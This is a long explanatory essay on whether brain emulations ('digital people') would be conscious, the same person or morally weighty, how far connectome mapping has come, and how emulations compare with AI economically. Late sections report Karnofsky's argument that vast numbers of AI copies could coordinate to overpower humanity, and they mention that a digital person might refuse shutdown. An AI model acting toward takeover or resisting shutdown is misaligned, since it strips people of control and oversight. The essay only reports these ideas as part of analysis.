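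### Does it take a living brain?

The philosopher Robert Long replied to Karnofsky in Experience Machines' *Digital people*. He draws on Peter Godfrey-Smith, who doubts that anyone could carry out the neuron replacement. Neurons are living cells that not only switch each other on and off but also respond to blood flow, to small molecules spreading through the brain and to events that regulate their genes. Godfrey-Smith argues that as chips replaced neurons, the brain would work differently and the person would therefore behave differently. Chalmers's argument would then no longer apply, because it assumes that behaviour stays the same.

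The neuroscientist Anil Seth develops the biological view further in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), where he argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Some neurons appear to fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals, so their signals are tied to their metabolism. Nitric oxide, which carries signals between neurons, passes freely through cell membranes, and silicon replacements would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. In a later essay, *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth concludes that the replacement argument "fails at its first hurdle".

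But an emulation doesn't need chips that can work inside a living brain. Long points out that a computer could simulate the nitric oxide, the blood flow and everything else that matters, at whatever level of detail is necessary. He thinks Karnofsky's conversation with his copy is a better argument than the neuron replacement, because a successful simulation would have all the same functions as the brain.

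Seth replies that a simulation usually lacks the properties of what it simulates, since a computer that simulates rain doesn't get wet. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, accepts the point about rain but observes that a simulated computer really is a computer. Unlike wetness, being a computer depends only on how a thing's parts affect one another, not on what they are made of. He and Seth disagree about whether consciousness is more like being wet or being a computer.

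Seth's positive case starts from the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals, including those from inside the body. He suggests that emotions are linked to predictions that keep the body within safe limits, and that this regulation extends down to single cells, which, unlike computers, continually rebuild themselves. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. Even if all of them matter, it doesn't follow that they are necessary for consciousness. Consciousness could have evolved in creatures that had to stay alive and still be possible in other things.

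Seth allows that artificial systems might be conscious if they were more like brains or living things, but this creates a different problem for Karnofsky. Ordinary software is easy to copy because it runs the same way on any suitable machine. Seth also discusses "mortal" computation, which is inseparable from the particular hardware it runs on. If consciousness requires something like that, a conscious artificial person might be about as hard to copy as a biological one, and any digital people who were easy to copy would not be conscious.

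Godfrey-Smith's point could also affect the economic argument, which depends on digital people behaving like humans. If simple models of neurons leave out too much, an emulation built from them might be bad at a job such as practicing law, as well as not being conscious. Simulating more of the biology could solve this, but it would require more computing power, so digital people would be fewer and more expensive.

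No behavioural test could show whether a digital person is conscious, because a perfect duplicate would pass even if it felt nothing. Chalmers expects that most people would stop doubting in practice once they had friends and relatives with partly silicon brains who behaved normally. He may be right about what people would believe, but their belief would still rest on behaviour, which can't settle the question.

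### What philosophers think

Karnofsky expected his view to be fairly common among philosophers of mind. He cited the 2009 PhilPapers survey, in which 56.5% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards physicalism, the view that the mind is physical, and 27.1% towards non-physicalism. Conscience and Consciousness' *Materialism Remains the Majority View…But Only Just!* (2021) reports a smaller gap in the 2020 survey, 51.9% to 32.1%.

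Whether someone accepts physicalism is also an imperfect guide to their views on digital people. A physicalist can hold that only living tissue is conscious, while Chalmers rejects physicalism but thinks a good enough simulation would be conscious. The 2020 survey described in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) asked more direct questions. About 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and many of the others were undecided. On mind uploading, which PhilPapers' *Survey questions* describes as "brain replaced by digital emulation", 54% answered "death" and just over a quarter answered "survival".

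Some of those who chose death may think the emulation would be conscious but would be somebody else, so the uploading result is weak evidence about whether digital people would have experiences. Caviola and Saad's participants were more confident that conscious digital minds are possible, but they were probably not representative.

### Is the copy the same person?

Suppose a clinic scans Dave's brain without harming him and starts an emulation. Chalmers calls the two resulting people BioDave and DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and keeps his house and friends. If DigiDave isn't Dave in this case, it is hard to see how destroying the original brain could make him Dave. On this reasoning, a scan that destroys the brain kills the patient.

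Chalmers also gives an argument for the opposite conclusion. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with equivalent circuits each month for 100 months. It would be strange if he died in any particular month, so he seems to survive the whole process. If he would also survive a replacement that took a few hours, or a few seconds, it is hard to see why an instant one would kill him.

These conclusions can't both be true. One way out is that Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave, though he is identical to neither. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that identity isn't what matters in such cases, and that having two successors with one's memories and character is about as good as ordinary survival. Another way out is that gradual replacement preserves a person only because of the intermediate stages, which an instant scan skips. Chalmers leans towards thinking people would survive a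 destructive scan, but he would hesitate before having one.

Philosophers' answers tend to follow their theories of what a person is. In the 2009 survey, 67% of philosophers who think survival depends on psychological continuity said that the traveller who is destroyed and copied elsewhere survives, and 22% said he dies. Among those who think survival depends on the body or brain, 12% said he survives and 70% said he dies.

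Karnofsky answers "Sort of, but it doesn't really matter much" when asked whether a digital copy of him would be him. He is right that it doesn't matter much for growth and wages, because those effects require only a few people to volunteer for a scan. The answer matters more to anyone who hopes to escape death by uploading, and to a temporary copy who must decide whether ending is a loss. It would also affect who inherits Dave's property if the scan destroys his brain.

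### Do a thousand identical lives count a thousand times?

In *Replication Ethics* (2019), the physicist Adrian Kent sets aside doubts about consciousness and identity to ask how much identical lives are worth. In his thought experiment, Alice, Bob and others are 21 and terminally ill, but their brains are intact. Programmers can scan them and let them live on in an isolated computer. The programmers can either emulate Alice's future life *N* times, with every experience exactly the same, or give *N* different people one life each. All the lives would be equally good, and nobody outside would ever observe them.

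If each life has value *V* and values simply add up, both options are worth *NV*. Repeating Alice's life would take fewer resources, because it needs only one scan, so the programmers should choose that. Kent describes two intuitions against this. The first, "replication futility", is that repeating Alice's life adds no value. The second, "replication inferiority", is the weaker intuition that *N* copies of her life are worth less than *N* different lives.

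One argument for futility starts from the view that experience depends only on information processing. If so, repeating the same processing on many machines might produce only a single set of experiences. Kent notes that even counting the runs is hard. For example, it isn't clear whether splitting every wire in the computer lengthwise would create two Alices.

Inferiority doesn't require that view. Someone could believe that every run of Alice's life is a separate experience and still think it unfair to give her *N* lives and everyone else none. Kent also finds a universe with a billion identical Alices less worth creating than one with a billion different people. If, say, each repetition were worth half as much as the one before, a billion Alices would be worth less than two lives.

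The same reasoning extends to lives that are almost identical. If one Alice briefly sees a slightly different shade of red, that can hardly turn a worthless repetition into a full extra life. But the reasoning then requires a measure of how different two lives must be to count separately, and Kent has no satisfactory one. He warns that people could use such a measure to dehumanise groups they dislike, and suggests that any sensible measure would count all humans now alive as entirely distinct.

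Most of the copies in Karnofsky's argument would differ much more than that. Ten thousand copies of one lawyer would have different clients and, after a few years, different friends and memories. A surgeon's temporary copies would share everything up to that morning, but each would add an hour with a different patient. Kent's question matters more for the largest populations. If the number of clearly different lives is limited, a large enough population must contain near-duplicates, and an estimate such as Bostrom's 10^38 people would overstate how much value there could be. Kent isn't sure that there is such a limit, or that it would be low enough to matter.

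Replication futility is much harder to accept when the lives are bad. Suppose someone publishes a digital person's file with a program that tortures her for an hour, and a million strangers run it with exactly the same result. If repetition adds nothing, the last 999,999 runs did no further harm, and preventing them would not have helped her.

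## How close is the technology?

Nobody has yet emulated any animal's brain, not even that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. To copy a human brain, researchers would have to map the structure of one person's brain, find out how its cells and connections behave, and run the resulting model with a body and surroundings. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

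They use "emulation" only for a model that gives the same outputs as the original brain for the same internal reasons. A language model trained on a lawyer's diary might imitate her style well without meeting this standard. If asked about a childhood holiday that the diary never mentions, the language model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would recall the holiday or say that it couldn't.

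### Mapping the wiring

Mapping a connectome destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from one slice to the next, and people correct its mistakes.

In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published the first complete connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain. It contains 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses, according to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. People spent 33 person-years correcting the first version (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). In September 2026, Google and the Janelia Research Campus published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. This map contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections (Gil, 2026, *Google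 Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain*).

No one has mapped a whole mammal brain. The largest piece mapped so far, published in 2025, is a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. It contains about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as the whole fly brain, and about 523 million synapses, ten times as many as the fly brain. But it is 0.2% of the mouse's brain, and people have corrected the tracing of only a small fraction of its neurons. The largest mapped piece of human brain is about the same size, less than a millionth of the whole. It has roughly 16,000 neurons, and people have fully checked 104 of them.

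### The price of a mouse

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated the cost of mapping all 70 million neurons in a mouse's brain. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Correcting the tracing by hand would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years. *Building Brains on a Computer*, a January 2026 essay from Asimov Press, cites these figures and projects that researchers could now do the job in about five years for $100 million.

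Nobody has tested that projection on a whole mouse brain. The projection relies on three recent methods. The first is expansion microscopy, in which technicians soak brain tissue in a polymer that swells it to twenty times its normal size. Details that used to require an electron microscope then become visible under a light microscope.

The second method, protein barcoding, gives each neuron its own colour. Tracing software often loses a thin fibre and then treats the next stretch as part of another cell. If both stretches have the same colour, the software can join them without human help. A barcode of 20 proteins, each present or absent, would allow about a million colours. The non-profit E11 Bio developed the barcodes that Asimov Press refers to.

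The third is PATHFINDER, a program that Google Research released in May 2025. It uses AI to trace neurons and can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour.

Most of the saving has to come from barcodes and PATHFINDER, because human proofreading made up at least 95% of Wellcome's estimate. At PATHFINDER's rate, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours. Many computers could share the work, but if each hour also took an hour of a person's time at $20, proofreading alone would cost about $150 million.

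The projection works out to about $1.40 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, and at roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. That is about a 165-fold fall, and costs would have to fall about another 70-fold to match the projection.

A human brain would produce 2,000 to 2,800 times as much image data as a mouse's. If the cost rose in proportion, mapping one person's brain would cost $200–280 billion, based on the projected price for a mouse. Investors might pay that for one person whom they could copy without limit. But Hanson's forecast that wages would fall close to the cost of hardware assumes 1,000 scanned people, and mapping that many would cost more than the world produces in a year. Digital people could therefore exist for some time before enough different people had been scanned for competition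 to push wages that low.

### What a scan leaves out

Even a perfect connectome would not be enough to run a brain. It gives the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, but Mineault notes that it omits the strength and signal delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of the neurons.

Counting the synapses between two neurons in a scan isn't enough to tell whether one neuron will make the other fire, because that also depends on how strong each synapse is. To use invented figures, suppose ten synapses lead from one neuron to another, and the second fires when its voltage rises by 10 millivolts. Ten signals arriving together will make it fire if each synapse adds 2 millivolts, but not if each adds half a millivolt.

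In a living animal, researchers can measure some of what is missing by recording neurons as the animal moves about, or by using light to switch chosen neurons on and off and watching how the others respond. But no one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in single-cell detail. Calcium imaging, the method that covers the most cells, typically takes 1 to 30 pictures a second, too slow to catch individual signals in many neurons. The table shows the state of mapping and recording according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

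| Animal | Most complete wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roundworm | Whole nervous system, about ten times over | About half |
| Fruit fly | Whole brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands |
| Young zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, tracing in progress | About 80% of the brain |
| Mouse | 0.2% of the brain | About a million, or 1% |
| Human | Less than a millionth of the brain | A few tiny regions, in patients |

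The gap between the two columns will probably widen. A preserved brain stays still throughout the scan, while recording neurons requires reaching deep into living tissue without damaging it. Zanichelli and colleagues think physical limits will make it extremely hard to record every neuron in a mammal's brain for the foreseeable future. Anyone emulating a person will therefore have to infer how most of that person's neurons behave from how they look.

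One proposal is to start with small animals. Researchers would record the neural activity of a fly or fish larva in detail, map the same animal's wiring, and work out which visible features predict a neuron's behaviour. They could then apply the same rules to a human scan. So far, researchers have very rarely recorded and mapped the same animal. Many different sets of synapse strengths can also fit the same recording, so experimenters would have to disturb the circuits as well as observe them.

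A 2024 model of the fly brain by Philip Shiu and colleagues worked surprisingly well despite its simplicity. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant, tuned by trial and error. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to neurons that control feeding. They also used the model to identify circuits for grooming.

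That success may not carry over to people. Flies' brains are all wired in much the same way, and Mineault notes that this wiring accounts for much of what flies do, whereas in the mammalian cortex much depends on learning. A fly can still feed with its synapses set to average strengths, but the same change would probably erase a lawyer's knowledge of the law.

Nobody knows how much other detail an emulation needs. It might have to include the brain's non-neuronal cells, its hormones, or the chemicals that change how whole circuits respond.

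### A computer and a body

Karnofsky guesses in his *Digital People FAQ* that today's computers could run an emulation, and that the hard part is observing what brains do. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai used 14,000 graphics processors to simulate as many neurons as a human brain has. The model ran at 1/120 of real speed.

The simulation wasn't an emulation of any particular person, though. The researchers had extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan of one of their own brains, and the scan was far too coarse to show single cells. They also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

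Even for simple office work, somebody has to decide how signals from the emulated brain will move a virtual finger. People with brain implants generally learn to control the connected devices, and Karnofsky expects digital people to learn the same way.

This requires an emulation whose connections change with experience. Asimov Press counts such changes among the essential parts of an emulation, along with a wiring diagram, accurate neural activity, and the effects of hormones and non-neuronal cells. No existing model has all of these parts.

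### Did Eon Systems upload a fly?

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, head of the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems, posted on X: "We've uploaded a fruit fly." He claimed 91% behavioural accuracy, according to Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026). In the company's video, a virtual fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off itself, and then eats.

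Two days later, Eon Systems explained how the program works in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The program repeats a cycle every 15 milliseconds. An event in the virtual world, such as dust landing on the fly's antennae, activates the corresponding sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model, and the activity spreads through the rest of the model. The program then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and translates their activity into instructions such as "turn left" or "groom". The body moves, which changes what the fly senses in the next cycle.

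| Part | What came from real flies | What engineers added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brain | Wiring of about 140,000 neurons | The same simplified model for every neuron |
| Vision | Wiring of the pathway that detects motion | Training on visual tasks |
| Body | Shape, from an X-ray scan | Simulated physics |
| Walking | Movements to imitate | A controller trained to imitate them |
| Commands | Neurons with a known role in walking, turning, grooming or feeding | The effect of each neuron on the body, set by hand |

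The trained controllers produced much of the behavior viewers saw. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn commands into coordinated leg movements, and Eon's model had none of them. Preserving Hope argues that the video would have looked much the same if a short script had replaced the brain model and made the body groom when dusty, feed when it touched sugar and otherwise walk.

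Eon Systems concedes most of this in its account. It calls the activity in the visual system "somewhat decorative" because that activity barely affected what the fly did. Learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing. The company also warns against treating the fly as proof that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does. Its account doesn't explain the 91% figure. An earlier announcement on Human Progress credited the fly's behaviours to the emulated brain's "own circuit dynamics", a stronger claim than the later account supports.

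Shahab Bakhtiari, a neuroscientist at the Université de Montréal, said that the company's post was not enough to validate its claims. Alexander Bates, a neurobiologist at Harvard, had expected such a big claim to come with a detailed account of the whole method. Andregg replied that he thinks of uploading as having different levels rather than being all or nothing. Preserving Hope points out that, by that standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body.

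Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, responded with an experiment. Her team connected a simulation of the roundworm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained the combination until the worm's network could control the fly's body. Worms have no legs, so the worm's wiring can't contain instructions for walking on six legs. Brunton told The Transmitter that "we need to be really careful in interpreting this kind of work." Eon set its commands by hand instead of training them, but in both cases lifelike movement is poor evidence that the brain model is faithful.

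What happens inside the model would be better evidence. A real fly has a ring of neurons that works as a compass. A patch of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. Researchers could check whether the same patch appears in the model and tracks the virtual fly's direction. They could also silence the same neuron in the model and in a living fly, and compare the effects. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* calls for researchers to agree on definitions and criteria for success before anyone makes such claims.

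The September 2026 map should make a better attempt possible because it includes the nerve cord, so a model could move its body through the fly's own circuits. Within days of the map's release, programmers had connected it to video games, including the rhythm game Beat Saber. The maker of the Beat Saber fly said it had been overtrained on one track and couldn't play others. Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly, and that getting a complete connectome to work from senses to movement is still a research problem.

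### When could a human emulation arrive?

Experts disagree even about the early steps. An undated article from MIT's McGovern Institute reports an estimate that a mouse connectome will take another 10 to 15 years, two to three times as long as Asimov Press projects. It adds that many neuroscientists think emulating a human brain is beyond current technology and computing power.

| Milestone | Sooner | Later |
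| --- | --- | --- |
| Emulation of a fly | Within years (Asimov Press) | Probably decades, according to many fly researchers (Preserving Hope) |
| Mouse connectome | About 5 years, with $100 million (Asimov Press) | 10 to 15 years (McGovern Institute) |
| Human emulation | Probably within a few decades (Asimov Press) | No good way to forecast, and nowhere near in 2021 (Karnofsky) |

The 2025 survey on digital minds can't settle how close the technology is, because its participants also counted conscious AI. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) describes a new review that sets out the scale of the technological challenge. A digital twin would recreate one particular brain and keep learning and adapting as the original would. Eon's fly would not qualify as a digital twin of a fly's brain, because it barely learns.

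Asimov Press's forecast for human brain emulation depends on further breakthroughs and an enormous investment. Its author thought the idea absurd in 2023 and changed his mind partly because of the three new mapping methods. But none of those methods measures how living neurons behave, so they do little to help with the part that is hardest to infer from a scan. The later dates seem more plausible if neuroscience continues at its present pace.

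Karnofsky's hope for an earlier date depends on AI speeding up research. For example, AI may replace billions of dollars' worth of human labour in proofreading.

Experiments on living cells would be harder to speed up. To learn how one type of neuron responds, a researcher guides a glass electrode into a single cell and keeps the cell alive while recording from it. A fly's brain has thousands of cell types. AI could choose the most informative experiments, and robots could run many at once, but each could go no faster than the cells. Karnofsky's route therefore needs AI that can run laboratories as well as analyse their results, and that AI would have to exist before the first human emulation.

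## Would digital people matter more than AI?

If emulation depends on AI that can run laboratories, digital people will arrive in a world that AI has already changed. Whether they would matter more than AI depends on which AI they are compared with. Large numbers of digital people would change the world much more than today's AI systems have, because those systems do only parts of many jobs. Digital people would have no clear economic advantage over AI that could do any desk job, and the remaining differences would be mostly moral and political. If such AI were already at work when digital people arrived, they would probably add little to output.

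The table compares emulations with present AI and with the AI that Karnofsky and Hanson have in mind when they write about human-level systems.

| | AI systems in 2026 | AI able to do any desk job | Emulations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Speed | Much faster than people at reading and writing | Perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed | Perhaps hundreds or thousands of times human speed, with enough hardware |
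| Scale | As many as the chips allow | As many as the chips allow | As many as the chips allow, with memory likely to run out first |
| Breadth of skill | Uneven | All desk work, by definition | Whatever the original could do or learn |
| Learning on the job | Mostly through notes | Enough to do the job | As in a person |
| Motives | Depend on training | Depend on training | The original's, at first |
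| Moral status | Unknown | Unknown | Probable, if simulating a brain is enough for experience |
| Legal standing | Property | Undecided | Undecided, but the original had rights |

AI already has the properties in the first three rows, and Karnofsky's argument about productivity depends mostly on these. Today's systems fall short of a digital person mainly in breadth and learning.

An emulation of the email worker would remember her clients because her synapses would change as she worked with them. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, usually keeps the same internal settings after training, so a copy that handles an account has to rely on notes. But AI developers, unlike the employer of 10,000 copied specialists, can combine what many copies have learned. They can collect records of what the copies did, train a new version on all the records, and replace every copy with it.

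### What AI workers have shown so far

Firms already use software workers that are quick and cheap to copy, so some of the effects that Karnofsky and Hanson predict might be visible by now. In the Persuasion interview *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the London School of Economics professor says AI will probably be as big a revolution for mental work as the industrial revolution was for physical work, but he finds little effect in employment figures. The amount of translation work hasn't dropped, even though translation looked like a solved problem, and the number of programmers hasn't fallen much. Some customer service agents have lost their jobs, while others have been rehired to do something else.

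Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* suggests that AI will take over many tasks within jobs, but perhaps not whole jobs. Suppose AI does 80% of a translator's work. She can then handle five times as many texts, and if lower prices bring in five times as many orders, nobody loses a job. A digital translator could also do the other 20%, so an employer who got more orders could copy the digital translator instead of hiring anyone. AI's small effect on employment is therefore weak evidence about digital people, who could do whole jobs.

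Garicano's views on growth apply much better to digital people. He expects AI to speed up productivity, but not nearly as much as many people in Silicon Valley predict, because slow steps will hold back the fast ones. AI could invent any number of compounds to treat cancer, but each would still need years of clinical trials and regulatory approval. If a drug takes two years to design and eight to test, even instant design would save only a fifth of the time, so digital chemists running at 1,000 times human speed could save no more than that.

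What AI systems can do also depends heavily on whether anyone can check the work. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, writes that progress on large software engineering ("SWE") tasks has been much faster than he expected. He forecast that by the end of 2026, AI systems would succeed half the time at fairly difficult tasks of this kind that take a person years or even decades. The forecast applies only to tasks that don't need many new ideas and whose results are easy and cheap to check.

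Copying a worker also multiplies the work that somebody has to check. If AI drafts 10,000 contracts a day and a lawyer needs an hour to review each one, the firm needs over a thousand lawyers. Copies of a good lawyer might need less supervision, because each would start with the record and habits that had earned the original her clients' trust. An AI system's record on contracts is weaker evidence than a human lawyer's of how it would handle a divorce. So digital people could have an advantage over today's AI in jobs where mistakes take years to discover, although every copy would share the original's blind spots.

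### Several hundred million copies

The argument about productivity applies almost unchanged to AI that can do the same work as a person. Karnofsky made the comparison himself in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. He argued that AI systems could overpower humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together to do it, even if none of them was more intelligent than a person.

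He supposes that around 2036 a company trains an AI system that can do anything a remote worker can do. Drawing on a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP/s. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, which is about 300 million years, or "several hundred million copies for about a year each".

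That is over 1,000 times as many workers as Google or Intel employs, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats this number as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware or find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. He thinks their "virtual economy" could end up at least as big as the human one.

Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is a tenth of Carlsmith's best guess for a human brain. At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, 10^30 operations would run 30 million copies for a year. However, Karnofsky notes that using Cotra's central estimates throughout would raise the number of copies, because training would also take more computing. Spread over a year, 10^30 operations come to about 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s, around half of what all the AI chips in the world could do in mid-2026 if they ran at their peak.

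AI companies now make similar estimates. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, describes a future AI system that could carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. He writes that the hardware used to train such a system could run millions of copies, in line with the size he says computer clusters should reach by about 2027. Each copy would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except when waiting for the physical world or other software. Three million copies at 50 times human speed would do as much thinking as 150 million at human speed, which is not far from Karnofsky's figure.

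Both estimates depend on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing than running a single copy, so whoever finishes training already has the hardware to run an enormous number of copies. This may not be true of emulations, whose main expense is likely to be the scan and the research behind it. The laboratory that made the first emulation might own enough hardware for only a few copies and have to rent more. Digital people could therefore be much scarcer at first than human-level AI.

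Hanson thinks AI would have the same effect on growth as emulations. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he writes that the world economy could double every few months or faster once human-level AI is as cheap to rent as a human worker. A typical factory already produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build, and with either technology, factories could make workers too. He expects the world to change more in the five years after AI becomes that cheap than in the previous three hundred.

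Digital people would still have a small edge over AI as consumers and with clients who insist on a human provider, but this wouldn't give them a clear lead in productivity. A digital person needs rest and may refuse to be shut down when her task is over, so an AI system that did the same work without these limits would be cheaper to employ.

### Why Hanson expected emulations first

Emulations are decisive in Hanson's account because he expected them long before any other AI could match a person. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he says the order matters more than the date. He argues that even if emulations took many centuries, they would still arrive before AI that people write or train in the usual way reached human level.

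At the rate of past progress Hanson observed, AI in a typical subfield would need two to four centuries to match human abilities. He assumes that AI improves in step with the rest of the economy. The world economy doubles about every 15 years, so three centuries contain 20 doublings. If emulations arrived when other AI was halfway to human level, ten doublings would remain. Once emulations had the economy doubling every month, those ten doublings would take ten months. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that as over 800 years, which Hanson considers long enough to deserve a book.

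People who found his book too tame most often objected that emulations would finish the remaining AI research within hours. If a million emulated AI researchers were each 100 times as good as the average researcher and ran at a million times human speed, they would raise research effort by a factor of 100 billion, assuming only a thousand average researchers had worked on the problem before. At that rate, three centuries of progress would take a tenth of a second.

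Hanson replies that a million people at a million times human speed would cost at least as much as a trillion people at human speed. The economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could pay for that, so an age of emulations would come first. He also thinks that most innovation comes from outside formal research and that fields depend on one another's advances. He says that where economists have measured the effect of adding researchers, progress looks roughly proportional to the square root of their number.

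Diminishing returns alone would not be enough to support his scenario. The square root of 100 billion is about 316,000, so the imaginary team would still get through three centuries of progress in about eight hours. His scenario depends mostly on his point about cost, which gets weaker as the economy grows. After ten monthly doublings, the economy would be a thousand times its starting size.

Emulations might also help AI research more directly, because researchers could look inside a working brain and try out changes. Hanson compares this to learning to program from someone else's tangled code after a computer has translated it into machine instructions. He doubts that it would double the speed of AI research relative to other fields, and if it did, five doublings would still remain. The period could also be longer because he expected computer hardware to improve more slowly than before,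 which would hold AI back. It could be longer still if half the economy's growth came simply from making more emulations, because the economy would then double twice for each doubling in innovation, leaving 20 doublings to go.

Hanson's doubts about adding researchers in bulk also apply to Karnofsky's expectation that huge numbers of AI researchers would quickly produce digital people. That expectation requires many copied minds to speed up a single difficult field, and brain emulation is particularly hard to speed up because much of the work consists of experiments on living cells. If Hanson is right, we should expect a long interval between human-level AI and the first emulation.

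### How the forecast has held up

Hanson's forecast about other AI was controversial from the start. Bayesian Investor's *AGI Timelines* (2016) calls it one of the most important assumptions in *The Age of Em* and reports Scott Alexander's complaint that Hanson rejected an expert survey that used validated methods in favor of informal surveys that suited his view better.

Hanson kept his view as language models attracted attention. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) summarises his view that it was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risks, since people would know more later. After the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E appeared, he still gave about 2150 as his median date for human-level AI, with wide uncertainty. He was "pretty sure" it wouldn't come within thirty years and offered to bet on it. He had left graduate school in 1983 because of exciting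 AI demonstrations, and had since seen equally exciting ones every decade.

Hanson preferred to look at where income goes. Far more goes to human workers than to machines, far more to machines than to computers, and far more to computers than to AI. He said it would be time to worry about AI displacing people once AI's share of income became high, and that this share had long been very low and was rising very slowly.

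This test can miss a lot of displacement. Suppose a translator charges $100 for a document and AI then does it for ten cents. If AI translates 90% of the documents and the total number stays the same, AI earns less than 1% of what customers spend on translation. Cheap copying pushes the price of work down towards the cost of hardware, as Hanson himself argues about emulations, so AI's income may stay small while it does a large share of the work. Employment is a better measure, and Garicano's examples show that it hasn't fallen much so far.

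Hanson's estimate implied that AI would need centuries more to match human skills in most subfields, but the Redwood researcher thinks there is a little under a 30% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028. He had previously put it at around 15%, and he says his guesses are unstable. Even if he is much too optimistic, AI systems that complete months-long software projects are hard to reconcile with a scenario where AI is still less than halfway to matching people when emulations arrive. Meanwhile, nobody has yet emulated a worm. A commenter on Hanson's Overcoming Bias post said it was past time to declare that it "has aged badly".

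Hanson has only partly changed his view. In Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, an interview given about ten years after his book came out, he grants that emulations are "not obviously" the first kind of human-level AI we'll get, but he still gives them a "substantial chance". He also defends the book with a weaker claim, that a future with even a 1% chance is worth one book in a hundred.

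He now fears, and perhaps expects, that the age of emulations will come later than he had hoped. He blames the damage humanity has done to cultural evolution, not language models. Three centuries ago there were hundreds of thousands of small peasant cultures, and those with harmful customs tended to die out. Today a few very large cultures share most of the world, too few for selection to work on. He expects our civilisation to peak, decline and give way to cultures that reject much of what we value. Emulations would still come eventually, after that. Such a decline would presumably delay other kinds of AI as well, so it gives no reason to expect emulations to win.

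Emulations could now come first only if AI stalled for decades while neuroscience continued. That could happen if training methods reached a limit, or if governments stopped the most advanced AI projects but not brain research. Otherwise Karnofsky's order, with AI first, is much more likely than Hanson's.

### Arriving second

Whether digital people or AI comes first matters a great deal for digital people themselves. In Hanson's scenario, digital people are the cheapest skilled workers available, and biological workers can't match their price. If AI comes first, digital people could be unable to compete with it.

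Suppose an emulation costs $20,000 a year to run and an AI system does the same job on a tenth of the hardware. Clients can get a year's work for about $2,000, so the emulation can't charge more than that and falls about $18,000 short of her running costs. Borrowing to make copies of herself would be pointless. The number of digital people would depend on how many their owners, relatives or governments chose to support, and Karnofsky's feedback loop would run on AI instead.

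Human-level AI could make digital people unnecessary, but this wouldn't necessarily keep their population small. AI could also make the economy grow fast, and savings would then earn high returns. If they earned 30% a year, someone with about $67,000 invested could run a digital version of herself indefinitely without it ever having to work.

An emulation might still earn a living if AI was no cheaper, perhaps because it needed as much computing as a brain to match a person's judgement, or if clients paid extra for human company. People might also want emulations to supervise AI systems. A biological supervisor who reads for eight hours can't keep up with thousands of AI workers running at 50 times her speed, but an emulation running as fast as the workers could, and copies of the emulation could take turns. Supervision may be the most valuable thing digital people could add to an economy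 that already had human-level AI, but they would have to arrive before the AI systems became too powerful to supervise.

Whichever kind of software worker came first would also shape the law. If AI systems came first and everyone assumed that they felt nothing, legislators would probably let server owners copy, alter and delete whatever they ran. By the time emulations arrived, large industries would depend on those rules, and someone would have to persuade legislators to make an exception for them. If emulations came first, lawyers would have spent years working out the rights of people who live on servers, and AI systems might later benefit from that work.

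AI could also prevent digital people from existing. In his 2022 post, Karnofsky says that if AI systems overpowered humanity, he would expect them to run the world according to whatever goals they had, which might have nothing to do with human values. There might then be nobody who wanted to emulate a human.

### Whose lives would they be?

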